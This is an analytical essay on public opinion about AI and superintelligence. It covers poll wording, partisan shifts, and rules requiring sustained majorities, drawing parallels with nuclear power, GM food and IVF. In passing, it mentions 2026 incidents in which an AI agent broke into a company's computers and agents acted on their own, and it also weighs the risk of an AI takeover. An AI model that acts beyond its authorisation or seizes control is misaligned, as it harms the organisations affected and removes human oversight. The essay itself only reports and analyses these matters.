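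The best test for a sudden change in opinion is Quinnipiac's question, because Quinnipiac asked it in March, before the incidents, and again in September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 2 points fewer than in March, while 34 percent expected more good both times. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March. If the September sample was about as large, the polls could have distinguished a change of 4 to 5 points from chance. They would very likely have detected a shift like the one after Three Mile Island, and probably even the 6-point rise in American opposition to nuclear power after Chernobyl.

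The share of people expecting harm in Quinnipiac's polls rose 9 points between April 2025 and September 2026, but the whole increase had happened by March 2026, before the summer's incidents. Someone who compared only the April 2025 and September 2026 results might blame those incidents for the increase.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a 3-point difference could easily be chance. The August poll was also taken after the first incidents, so it doesn't measure opinion before they happened.

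YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, suggests a larger change. YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are, and people may have come to see those risks as more serious without changing what they expect from AI in daily life. An AI agent breaking into a company's computers has little obvious connection with using a chatbot at home. Quinnipiac's result is therefore evidence that people haven't turned against AI in general, but it doesn't show whether they have become more afraid of a catastrophe.

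Comparing different pollsters can't settle that question. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI development was moving too fast. In late September, after the incidents, 64 percent said so in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The lower figure doesn't show that the incidents reassured people, because the two organisations recruit respondents differently. Their polls also differed in the share who said AI was moving too slowly, which was 2 percent for YouGov and 8 percent for AP-NORC.

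Low trust may partly explain why opinion changed so little. In May, only 27 percent told Gallup they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly at least to some extent, so many people may have felt the incidents confirmed what they already thought. People also worried more about other humans than about AI agents. Even in September, 52 percent told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about agents acting on their own.

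Pew finished its 2026 interviews in June and Gallup in May, both before the incidents. If they keep to their annual schedule, their next surveys will come nearly a year after the incidents. Much of the initial reaction to Three Mile Island faded within five months, so the surveys could miss a similarly brief shift in opinion.

### The parties have changed places

In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026, the figures were 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats. The parties moved in opposite directions after 2023, so the overall share hardly changed. The gap between them nearly closed in 2025 and has since widened to 7 points, half its 2021 size.

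Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. Zaller's account would predict this if people with strong ideologies pay closer attention to their leaders. President Trump backs fast AI development and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But Republican concern had already fallen from 59 to 55 percent by August 2024, before he returned to office, so his position may explain only part of the decline.

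Attitudes toward the government seem to depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Trust in the CDC shifted similarly when its leadership changed. A poll on whether the public accepts a government's plan for superintelligence could partly measure support for the president.

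The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called its risks very serious. But similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and 39 percent of all adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a YouGov survey from September, concludes that views of AI don't closely follow partisanship.

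Democrats and Republicans are dividing over how harmful AI is and how fast it should develop, but not yet over whether humans should stay in control. Pew's 7-point gap is small compared with their 40-point gap in 2024 on the importance of childhood vaccination.

### What polls have asked about superintelligence

The most widely cited poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and published the results three days before its *Statement on Superintelligence* circulated. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives two often-repeated figures, 64 percent and 5 percent.

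The 64 percent combines respondents who said superhuman AI should never be developed with those who said it should not be developed until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. The 5 percent said it should be developed "as quickly as possible". By subtraction, about 31 percent gave another answer or none. The institute describes the 5 percent as supporters of "fast, unregulated development", though someone could want fast development and still accept regulation.

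Some people reject a technology permanently, while others would accept it once scientists considered it safe. If scientists reach that consensus, the two groups may disagree completely. The institute's summary combines them in its 64 percent figure for superhuman AI. For "expert-level AI", 17 percent said it should never be developed and 40 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety. If opinion on superhuman AI was split similarly, most of the 64 percent might eventually support building it.

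The 64 percent also does not measure support for the Statement's second condition, public buy-in, because respondents who chose to wait for scientific agreement did not have to say whether the public should also approve. The Pro-Human AI Declaration reports a different poll, in which 69 percent agreed with a prohibition, and that poll's question did mention both conditions.

The institute also found that 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, a separate result with the same figure. In the same survey, 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. At least 37 percent must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. Many people may have been endorsing caution, however the question described it.

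The institute called its survey, to its knowledge, the first large public one to address such systems specifically, but an earlier poll had asked about superintelligence. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 63 percent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's figure two years later was almost the same, but this does not show that opinion was stable, because the 2023 question was about preventing superintelligence and the later figure includes people willing to accept it under a condition.

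Later polls have mostly asked about AI development in general. A Politico poll from 13 to 15 September 2026, described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), asked whether to pause or continue development. A Quinnipiac poll that month offered four options, including stopping and slowing down.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% |
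| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI, or not until it is proven safe | 64% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down development | 47% |

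Support for a halt was 18 points lower in the Quinnipiac poll than in the Politico poll, probably in large part because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead. Someone designing a poll could try to produce or avoid a majority for stopping AI by choosing whether to offer that intermediate option. The polls agree more closely that most Americans want less haste. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent chose stopping or slowing down, and 86 percent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed development.

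### Competition with China and the promise of benefits

When pollsters make people choose between developing AI carefully and staying ahead of other countries, a majority usually chooses careful development. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said safe and responsible development was more important, while 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Supporters of rapid development often argue that if the United States slows down, China will build powerful AI first. The AI Policy Institute presented this argument in five different ways in a 2023 poll, and a majority rejected it each time.

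The result changes when people can support both aims. CBS News found that most Americans thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted to stop AI completely. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half called competing with China extremely or very important, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

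These answers are compatible, since a person can want the United States to lead and still put safety first. But "careful" and "responsible" are attractive words, and few people would choose their opposites. Respondents were not asked whether they would keep a prohibition on superintelligence if they believed China was about to build it. That would be a harder test of support for the prohibition, and the outcome of an actual dispute over lifting it might depend on the answer.

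How much benefit people expect from AI also depends on its use. In a 2024 Pew survey, 17 percent of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but 44 percent expected a positive effect on medical care, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Europeans similarly welcomed biotechnology in medicine but rejected it in food. A question that introduced superintelligence as a way to cure diseases could well produce more support than one that gave no purpose.

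The same Pew survey found that 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, more than three times the share of the public. Experts' optimism has evidently not persuaded most people so far. A formal scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe might persuade more of them, but public approval would not follow automatically.

### Five years of opinion on a technology that does not exist

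The repeated surveys described here all cover AI that people already use, not superintelligence. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans how AI compared with people at tasks such as driving and giving medical advice, and both times they rated AI below people on every task. Their opinion of AI they consider less capable than people is weak evidence of what they would think of AI that outperformed all humans at nearly everything.

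Five years is also too short a period to tell whether the current level of concern will last. Pew's total has been steady since 2023, but that is only four readings over three years. Supporters of GM food in Spain and of nuclear energy in the United States stayed ahead for much longer than that before losing their lead. The AI polls cover too little time for generational replacement to have had much effect, and there was no AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island or Chernobyl in that period.

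A further problem with polls on superintelligence is that respondents must imagine the technology. The Future of Life Institute gave its respondents a short description, and about half expected superhuman AI within five years, so many were at least judging something they thought they would live to see. The 1969 Harris poll on IVF had the same problem, and its results were a poor guide to how readily Americans would accept the procedure after the first IVF birth.

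## Requiring a majority over several years before approval

A poll that found a majority for building superintelligence might reflect only a brief swing in opinion. In August 1979, five months after Three Mile Island, supporters of new nuclear plants led by 19 points in the Harris poll, but by the autumn they were behind. A sustained-majority rule, which counts support only if it lasts over several polls, would guard against such swings, but seemingly technical details of the rule can decide the outcome.

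### How the details affect the result

The drafters would have to choose how much time should pass between the first poll and the last, and how far apart the polls should be. Polls a few months apart mostly measure the same opinion, so the rule needs a minimum gap. It also needs a maximum, because a majority could disappear and return between widely spaced polls without anyone noticing. Gallup, for example, let 14 years pass between its first two polls on childhood vaccination, which is long enough for this to happen.

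They would also have to say what happens when a reading fails. A reading can fail by chance even when most people support the technology. If a share *p* of the public is in favour, the probability *q* that a random sample of *n* people shows a majority is approximately:

*q* = Φ((*p* − 0.5) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*))

Here Φ uses the normal curve to convert a distance in standard errors into a probability. The probability that four independent polls all show a majority is *q*⁴. The table gives the results for polls of 1,000 people.

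| True support | One poll shows a majority | Four out of four do | At least three out of four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 49% | 26% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 31% |
| 51% | 74% | 29% | 72% |
| 52% | 90% | 65% | 94% |
| 54% | 99% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If true support is 48 percent, a single poll wrongly shows a majority about one time in ten, while four polls in a row do so about once in 10,000. But if true support is 52 percent, at least one of the four polls fails to show a majority about a third of the time, or almost half the time with a design effect of 1.5. Someone who thinks a mistaken approval would be permanent may accept this higher risk of wrongly withholding approval. The drafters could reduce it by allowing one of the four polls to fall short or by using larger samples. With 4,000 people in each poll and true support of 52 percent, all four polls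 would show a majority 98 percent of the time.

Restarting the count after every failure gives supporters as many attempts as they like. If *q* is the chance that a single poll shows a majority, the average number of polls needed to get four majorities in a row is (1 − *q*⁴)/((1 − *q*)*q*⁴). That is about 5 polls when true support is 52 percent, 30 when it is 50 percent, and nearly 10,000 when it is 48 percent. With an evenly divided public, polls every three months would produce the required run by chance after seven and a half years on average. Holding the polls on fixed dates, set well apart, would largely prevent this.

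### Why four polls can share one error

These calculations assume that the errors in the four polls are independent. Sampling errors are independent because each poll draws new people, but a fault in the question or in how a pollster recruits respondents biases all four polls in the same direction.

Suppose a pollster's method always overstates support by 4 points. If 48 percent of the public is in favour, the polls will show 52 percent on average, and the probability of four majorities in a row rises from about one in 10,000 to 65 percent. Repeating the poll cannot reveal the error, and a larger sample makes a false majority more likely. With 4,000 people in each poll, all four would show a false majority 98 percent of the time.

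An error of that size is realistic. Bisconti's online survey and Gallup's telephone poll asked Americans nearly the same question about nuclear energy in 2025, and opposition was 7 points lower in Bisconti's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. The drafters could require majorities in polls from several organisations that use different methods and wordings. This would expose an error made by only one of them, but not errors they share, such as missing people who never answer surveys.

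### The rule applied to past technologies

Applying one version of such a rule to technologies with a long polling record shows how it would have worked. In this version, supporters must outnumber opponents in four consecutive polls from the same series, spanning at least six years. The count restarts if supporters tie with or trail opponents in any poll.

| Series | When it meets the rule | Support at that point | What followed |
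|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, Australia | 1987 at the earliest | About 69% or more | 86% in 2001 |
| Using nuclear energy, United States | 2010 | 62% | Majority opposed in 2016, 61% in favour in 2025 |
| GM food, average of 12 EU countries | Never | – | 28% in 2010 |
| GM food, Spain | 2005 | 53% | 35% in 2010 |
| Importance of childhood vaccination, United States | 2024 | 69% | 72% in 2026 |

Four of the five series meet the rule, and in two of those the majority reversed within six years. American support for nuclear energy met the rule a year before the Fukushima accident, when support was at the highest level Gallup has ever recorded. Spanish support for GM food met it just before collapsing.

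Support for vaccination shows a different weakness in the rule. It met the rule at the fourth reading, in 2024, even though it had fallen 25 points since the first. A rule based only on which side is ahead will miss a decline until the majority is gone. The drafters could also require that support not fall by more than a set amount between the first and last readings.

Extending the required period from six years to ten would have helped only a little. Spanish GM food would have failed by a single year, but nuclear energy would still have passed in 2014. A higher threshold of 60 percent in every reading would have worked better, because IVF and vaccination would have passed while nuclear energy and Spanish GM food would have failed. But this threshold was chosen after seeing the results, and five series are far too few to establish that 60 percent is the right number.

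The drafters could instead require majorities among the supporters of both main parties. Gallup found that Democratic support for nuclear energy exceeded 50 percent only four times between 1994 and 2025 and never passed 54 percent. A two-party requirement would almost certainly have kept nuclear energy from passing in 2010. It would also give the leaders of either party a near-veto if their supporters follow them as Zaller's account suggests.

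A more basic limitation is that these series cannot show how support would have developed under a prohibition, because respondents were judging technologies with a record. IVF, reactors and vaccines were all in use while pollsters asked about them, and Spanish farmers were already growing GM maize for some of the period.

### Constitutions that put an election between two decisions

Some governments already require lasting support for constitutional changes. *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the main part of the Swedish constitution, requires the parliament, the Riksdag, to approve an amendment twice in identical words, with a general election between the two decisions. The proposal must normally reach the chamber at least nine months before that election. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* says the purpose is to protect democracy by leaving time to reflect and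 work out the consequences.

The time between the two decisions varies widely. According to the Riksdag's *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association* (2026), members first voted for a constitutional right to abortion on 20 May 2026 and confirmed it on 11 November, less than six months later. Karpmyr reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (2026) that a new rule on dismissing parliamentary ombudsmen had to wait from June 2023 to November 2026. Both amendments went through one election, and the waits differed only because the first decisions came at different points in the election cycle. Requiring an election between the two decisions therefore does not guarantee any particular length of time for reflection.

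The Riksdag has decided that the procedure is too easy. Under changes it confirmed on 4 November 2026, at least half of all members must support an amendment the first time and at least two-thirds the second time, according to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026). Karpmyr gives 1 April 2027 as the starting date. An amendment that first passes with a narrow majority will have to gain support before the second vote.

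Swedish voters influence a pending amendment mainly by choosing between parties in an election, where many other issues also affect their choice. A third of the members of parliament can force a referendum on the amendment, held on the same day as the election. The amendment is rejected if most of those who vote in the referendum oppose it and the votes against it also exceed half of the valid votes in the election.

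Norway requires only one parliamentary vote to amend its constitution, though it is often cited alongside Sweden, which requires two. Under Article 121, members of parliament propose an amendment during one term, and the next elected parliament decides on it by a two-thirds majority. Voters can therefore change the parliament between the proposal and the vote.

The American state of Nevada comes closest to a sustained-majority rule, because a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens must win a majority of the popular vote at two general elections in a row, two years apart. The table shows what happened to five such amendments.

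| Proposal | In favour, first vote | In favour, second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive electricity market | 72.4% (2016) | 32.9% (2018) |
| Half of electricity from renewable sources by 2030 | 59% (2018) | Approved (2020) |
| Open primaries and ranked-choice voting | 52.9% (2022) | 47.0% (2024) |
| Right to abortion | About 64% (2024) | 63.3% (2026, unofficial) |
| Identification for voters | About 73% (2024) | 62.3% (2026, unofficial) |

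Nevada's proposal for ranked-choice voting, in which people rank candidates in order of preference, shows how a second vote can stop a proposal that first passed narrowly. But the two votes did not involve all the same people. Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 3, Top-Five Ranked-Choice Voting Initiative (2024)* gives certified counts of about 992,000 votes in 2022 and 1,412,000 in 2024, when there was also a presidential election. Votes in favour rose by about 139,000 and votes against by about 281,000. The proposal could therefore have lost even if everyone from 2022 had voted the same way again, provided the additional voters opposed it by two to one. Some Nevadans probably did change their minds, since The Nevada Independent's *Nevadans reject open primary, ranked-choice voting ballot measure* (2024) reports that the major parties and other opponents attacked the proposal as confusing, but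 it is impossible to tell how many from the totals.

The electricity proposal, which would have ended the monopoly of NV Energy, the state's main power company, lost far more support. Its results in the two votes, both given in the Guinn Center's *Recapping the 2018 General Election Ballot Initiatives in Nevada*, were almost 40 points apart. After the first vote, Governor Brian Sandoval told legislators that Nevadans would probably get to choose their supplier, and The Nevada Independent's *How energy choice, the most expensive ballot question in Nevada history* reports that the change seemed inevitable through much of 2017 and 2018. Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 3, Changes to Energy Market and Prohibit State-Sanctioned Electric-Generation Monopolies* reports that the opposing committee raised $910,000 in 2016, mostly from a union of electrical workers. In 2018 a new opposing committee raised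 almost $64 million, nearly all of it from NV Energy, and outspent the supporters by about two to one.

Nevada's results are evidence against the idea that a 60 percent threshold would identify lasting support. The voter identification and electricity proposals began with almost equal majorities, but voters approved the first again and rejected the second by two to one. The renewable energy proposal started at 59 percent, according to a voter guide from the Nevada Legislature, and passed again in 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 6, Renewable Energy Standards Initiative (2020)*. Support for abortion rights hardly changed between the 2024 figure in MundoNow's *Abortion Rights 2026* (2026) and the early count in the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada voters approve abortion rights and voter ID constitutional amendments*. Most Americans had heard the arguments about abortion many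 times, while few Nevadans had probably thought much about the structure of the electricity market before 2016. Voters' familiarity with the opposing case may have mattered more than the size of the first majority.

### The case for waiting

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman gives the best-known defence of requiring a public to prove its support over time. In the first volume of *We the People* (1991), he distinguished everyday decisions by elected politicians from rare decisions by the people themselves. In his view, a movement earns the right to speak for the people only after it has persuaded an unusual number of citizens to take its proposal seriously, given opponents a fair chance to organise, and kept majority support through repeated debate. In the second volume (1998), he proposed putting constitutional changes to American voters at two successive presidential elections.

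Ackerman thinks the years matter because opponents can use them to argue their case. The electricity vote is a good example of this if Nevadans learned something from the second campaign, but a poor one if NV Energy's spending simply decided the result. Both could be partly true, so a rule that requires time for argument also needs some limit on how much one side can spend on it.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses delay as a protection against passion, since strong emotions such as anger and fear tend to fade and people who have to wait before acting may no longer want to. The Harris polls after Three Mile Island fit this fairly well, as supporters of nuclear power regained 18 points of their lead in five months. But brief swings are less common than one would expect from this argument. Page and Shapiro found fluctuation on only 18 percent of the questions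 they could test, and Swiss opposition to nuclear power after Fukushima hardly weakened between 2012 and 2014. A wait of several years would screen out some short-lived majorities, mostly around dramatic events, but would otherwise make little difference.

Elster also came to doubt that a society binding itself is like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. A constitution often binds people other than those who wrote it, and the people who write it may be acting in a crisis. Both doubts apply to superintelligence. If legislators adopted a prohibition just after an alarming incident and set a demanding condition for lifting it, a frightened majority would be restricting a calmer one later.

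Supporters of the prohibition can reply that a later majority could still repeal it. This reply supports a stricter standard for lifting the prohibition than for imposing it, but does not show how much stricter. Hardin quotes Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, as saying that the developers never asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable and that his institute did. The institute had polled 2,000 Americans once. Under a sustained-majority rule, such a poll with the opposite result would count as only one reading toward approval.

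### What a delay would cost

A six-year rule would have kept Australians from using IVF until at least 1987, seven years after the country's first IVF birth, even though most of them approved of it throughout. The treatment would have come too late for couples who were in their late thirties when the wait began. Superintelligence could in principle cure diseases, so if the rule delayed it unnecessarily, people could die of diseases it could have cured.

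Whether the wait is worthwhile depends heavily on the risk. Suppose superintelligence would bring the same benefit every year for *H* years, and a takeover would destroy all of it. A wait of *T* years gives up *T* years of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a takeover by more than about *T*/*H*. For a six-year wait and a thousand years of benefit, that is 0.6 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent could easily believe six more years would reduce it by that much. If the risk is 0.01 percent, as Dean Ball estimates, removing it completely would justify a wait of only about five weeks.

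The calculation treats a benefit in a thousand years as equal to one today, and it leaves out any harm from a takeover beyond the lost benefits. It also exposes a problem with requiring public support, because waiting lowers the risk only if people learn something in the meantime. The Statement separately requires scientific consensus on safety, and after that consensus, several more years of polling might reduce the danger very little. The stronger defence of requiring public support is that people are entitled to a say in a decision that would change their lives, regardless of how that affects the risk.

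Pollsters could shorten the delay by starting while scientists were still working on safety. If the research took longer than six years, the rule would then add no time. But respondents in those early polls would be predicting what they would think once superintelligence was safe. Some of the polls would need to come after scientists reached a consensus on safety, when respondents could judge the evidence for it.

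### Rivals who do not wait

If a country waits alone, someone else may build superintelligence first. Its public would then have to live with the technology without having approved it, which is less consent than even a hasty majority at home would have given. Requiring a majority over several years therefore makes sense only as part of an international agreement that rivals can verify.

If an agreement requires majority support in every member country, the rule becomes much harder to meet. With true support of 52 percent in each of five countries, the probability of majorities in four independent polls is about 65 percent for one country but about 11 percent for all five. At 54 percent support, the probability for all five is about 89 percent. A common threshold just above half would leave the result largely to chance. In countries where people cannot safely criticise their government, polls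 might not measure consent at all.

Legislators could also provide an emergency exception. Swedish law has two possible models. The parliamentary committee responsible for the constitution can waive the nine-month period for an amendment if five-sixths of its members agree. For many laws that restrict rights, as few as ten members of the Riksdag can force a wait of at least twelve months, unless five-sixths of those voting choose to pass the law at once. A provision like the second would let a very large majority act quickly on superintelligence, while a narrow one would have to wait. But fear of a rival could produce a five-sixths majority in a few weeks, and the delay is meant to prevent decisions made in that kind of fear.

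### Majorities that nobody has challenged

Support can last because most people aren't paying attention. Americans bought GM food for two decades, most of them without knowing it, and Danes went almost forty years with little reason to reconsider nuclear power. A steady majority in the polls in either case would have been weak evidence that people had considered the arguments and accepted them. The electricity proposal in Nevada had 72 percent support while its main opponent stayed out of the campaign.

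A rule could make this less likely by attaching real consequences to the measurements of public opinion. Opponents have much more reason to campaign before a vote that could lift a prohibition than before an ordinary poll. Pollsters can also present both sides before asking. The French survey of June 2022 did this, and a majority still supported nuclear power, though the exposure to the other side was brief.

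It would also be useful to check how strongly people support a technology, which would help define the word "strong" in the Statement. In 2025, Gallup found 61 percent in favour of nuclear energy, but only 29 percent strongly in favour. People who "somewhat" favour a technology are probably the easiest to sway, though Gallup's figures alone do not show that. A requirement that strong supporters outnumber strong opponents would be simple to add, and nuclear energy would have met it in 2025 by 29 percent to 15.

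### Support that no event has tested

The hardest objection to answer is that no public can show in advance how it would react to an accident with a technology that does not exist yet. American support for nuclear energy met the six-year rule in 2010, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and still did not last. Support for superintelligence would have been tested even less. Pollsters could describe an accident and ask people whether they would still be in favour, but Verplanken's panel suggests that people are poor judges of how their own opinions have changed, and they are unlikely to be better at predicting future changes.

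The same gap could also count against approval. Most Americans accepted IVF within two weeks of hearing about a healthy baby. A rule requiring a lasting majority before anyone attempted the procedure would have prevented that birth, which probably did the most to win people over. A prohibition on superintelligence could prevent a similar success.

Accidents with weaker AI systems provide a partial test. The incidents of summer 2026 barely changed the answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life, which suggests that opinion on ordinary AI can withstand such news. But people's reaction to a small accident may be a poor predictor of their reaction to a large one. In the countries that Bauer and colleagues studied, the response to Chernobyl predicted the response to Fukushima, but the response to Three Mile Island, a much smaller accident, did not.

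## Keeping or withdrawing consent after approval

Even a majority that has lasted for years can disappear after approval, as American support for nuclear energy did between 2010 and 2016. A rule could therefore let the public withdraw its consent later. The value of that right depends on whether people can still stop using the technology and whether governments act when opinion changes.

### What people can take back

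IVF and vaccination are largely individual choices. Couples who lose confidence in IVF can decline it without waiting for a majority, and British parents could do the same with the MMR vaccine after 1998. Refusing a vaccine puts other people at risk, but parents who change their minds can usually still have their children vaccinated.

Shops and governments can keep GM food off the market. When European supermarkets did this, shoppers lost little because other ingredients were available. Crops already in the fields are harder to recall because their pollen and seeds can spread.

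Closing a reactor is more expensive, because someone has to replace the electricity, dismantle the plant and store the waste. Closure can also become irreversible. Taiwan's state power company, Taipower, is preparing to restart two closed plants. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026) reports that Taipower ruled out restarting a third, whose reactors closed in 2018 and 2019, because the equipment had aged too badly. A majority that withdraws its consent may therefore be deciding for later majorities too.

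### Sweden's phase-out and its repeal

Swedes voted on nuclear power only after their country had committed itself to it. According to Ragnarson (1980), in *Before & After*, engineers and parliament had in effect made the choice about 15 years earlier, when hardly anyone took an interest in energy supply. The first commercial reactor started in 1972. Holmberg and Hedberg (2013), in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*, report that in the first opinion poll, in December 1973, 43 percent had no definite view and 61 percent of the rest favoured expansion. By January 1975, after the Centre Party had turned against nuclear power, 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed expansion.

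The Three Mile Island accident led Sweden's Social Democrats to accept a referendum on nuclear power, held in March 1980. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* reports that two options, which won 18.9 and 39.1 percent of the vote, allowed more reactors to start up but called for phasing out nuclear power when the plants reached the end of their lives. A third option, which won 38.7 percent, would have stopped construction and closed every reactor by 1990.

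Swedish voters had no option to keep nuclear power permanently in the 1980 referendum, so observers disagreed about what they had decided. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reported a clear pro-nuclear majority of 58 percent. Abrahamson and Johansson (1980), in *Summary of the Swedish Nuclear Power Referendum*, called such reports mistaken and said the vote meant that all nuclear plants would close within about 25 years. Parliament chose 2010 as the final year for nuclear power, and five more reactors started up between 1981 and 1985.

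In 1989, nine years after the referendum, Swedes still seemed to support nuclear power while wanting to abolish it eventually. People who called themselves supporters outnumbered opponents by 12 points. In another survey that year, 64 percent wanted to abolish nuclear power in the long run and 24 percent wanted to keep using it. Holmberg and Hedberg see no paradox in this, because the Social Democrats had campaigned for using nuclear power in the near future and abolishing it later.

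In 1997 the Swedish parliament dropped the 2010 deadline, although 51 percent still wanted to abolish nuclear power eventually and only 26 percent wanted to keep it. The same decision began the phase-out by closing the two Barsebäck reactors, one in 1999 and the other in 2005. Parliament then repealed the phase-out in 2010 and allowed up to ten new reactors to replace the old ones.

More people supported the repeal than opposed it at the time, but this lead did not last. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman, 2025) reports that 44 percent wanted to keep using nuclear power in 2010 and 39 percent wanted to abolish it. In 2020, 31 percent wanted to keep it and 49 percent wanted to abolish it. By 2022, 54 percent were for keeping it and 31 percent were against. A review of the repeal after ten years would have found that the public had withdrawn its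 support, even though a majority favoured keeping nuclear power two years later.

Political parties helped cause some of these changes. Holmberg and Hedberg used panel surveys to follow individual voters, and found that 71 percent of those who changed their opinion between 1979 and 1980 moved towards their own party's position. In the 1980s, when the parties argued less about nuclear power, only about 40 percent did. The Christian Democrats campaigned for nuclear power before the 2018 election, and the share of their sympathisers who wanted to keep using it rose from 23 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2019, though some of the rise may have come from supporters of nuclear power joining the party.

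### Italy and Germany

Italians voted on nuclear power twice, each time after a major accident abroad. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, large majorities repealed laws that had helped the government find and finance sites for reactors. The last existing plants shut by 1990, although the questions had not mentioned closing them. Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring nuclear power back. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 percent of voters rejected the plan, on a turnout of about 55 percent.

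Campaigners had requested Italy's 2011 vote on nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, so the accident did not cause the vote, but it probably made the result more lopsided. Other questions on the ballot, including one on water privatisation, may also have raised turnout. Italians had not reversed their view ten years later. Brugidou and Bouillet describe opposition as still predominant and entrenched before the war in Ukraine raised support for nuclear power in 2022.

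Germany changed its nuclear policy twice in less than a year. A 2002 law had limited the reactors' operating lives, a 2010 law extended them, and after Fukushima a 2011 law restored the phase-out, to finish by the end of 2022. According to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase out says survey* (2023), 54 percent supported Chancellor Angela Merkel's faster exit in June 2011, but by April 2023 only a third thought it right to close the last plants. Support for closing them was highest among people aged 18 to 34, at 50 percent.

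By then the government had postponed the closures by three and a half months because of the energy crisis, according to OSW's *It is official* (2023). The American Nuclear Society's *German public supports nuclear power* (2023) describes another survey, in which 71 percent wanted to continue using nuclear energy. The last three reactors nevertheless closed on 15 April 2023. Two weeks later the Bundestag (2023) rejected a bill against the phase-out by 551 votes to 64. The margin is weak evidence of members' views on nuclear power, because the bill came from the far-right AfD, whose proposals the other parties routinely reject.

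### Taiwan's failed referendum

In Taiwan, too, public support for nuclear power returned before the last reactor closed. The Democratic Progressive Party passed a law to phase out nuclear power soon after taking office in 2016. Voters repealed that law in 2018, but the government refused to extend any reactor's life. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports that the last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, disconnected from the grid in May 2025 when its 40-year licence expired.

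In August 2025, Taiwanese voted on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should operate again once the authorities confirmed that it was safe. About 4.34 million people voted yes and 1.51 million voted no, or 74 percent to 26. But passage also required yes votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5 million, and turnout was just under 30 percent. The proposal failed, and the authorities cannot resubmit it for two years. A poll published that month found 66.4 percent in favour, according to Arab News' *Taiwan’s vote on restarting nuclear plant fails*.

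Both sides said the result supported them. bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan’s vote to switch on nuclear power falls short* reports that the magistrate of the plant's county took the abstentions as a rejection of nuclear energy, while an opposition leader pointed to the large majority among those who voted. In the township nearest the plant, 60.7 percent voted yes, but turnout was 27.3 percent, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026).

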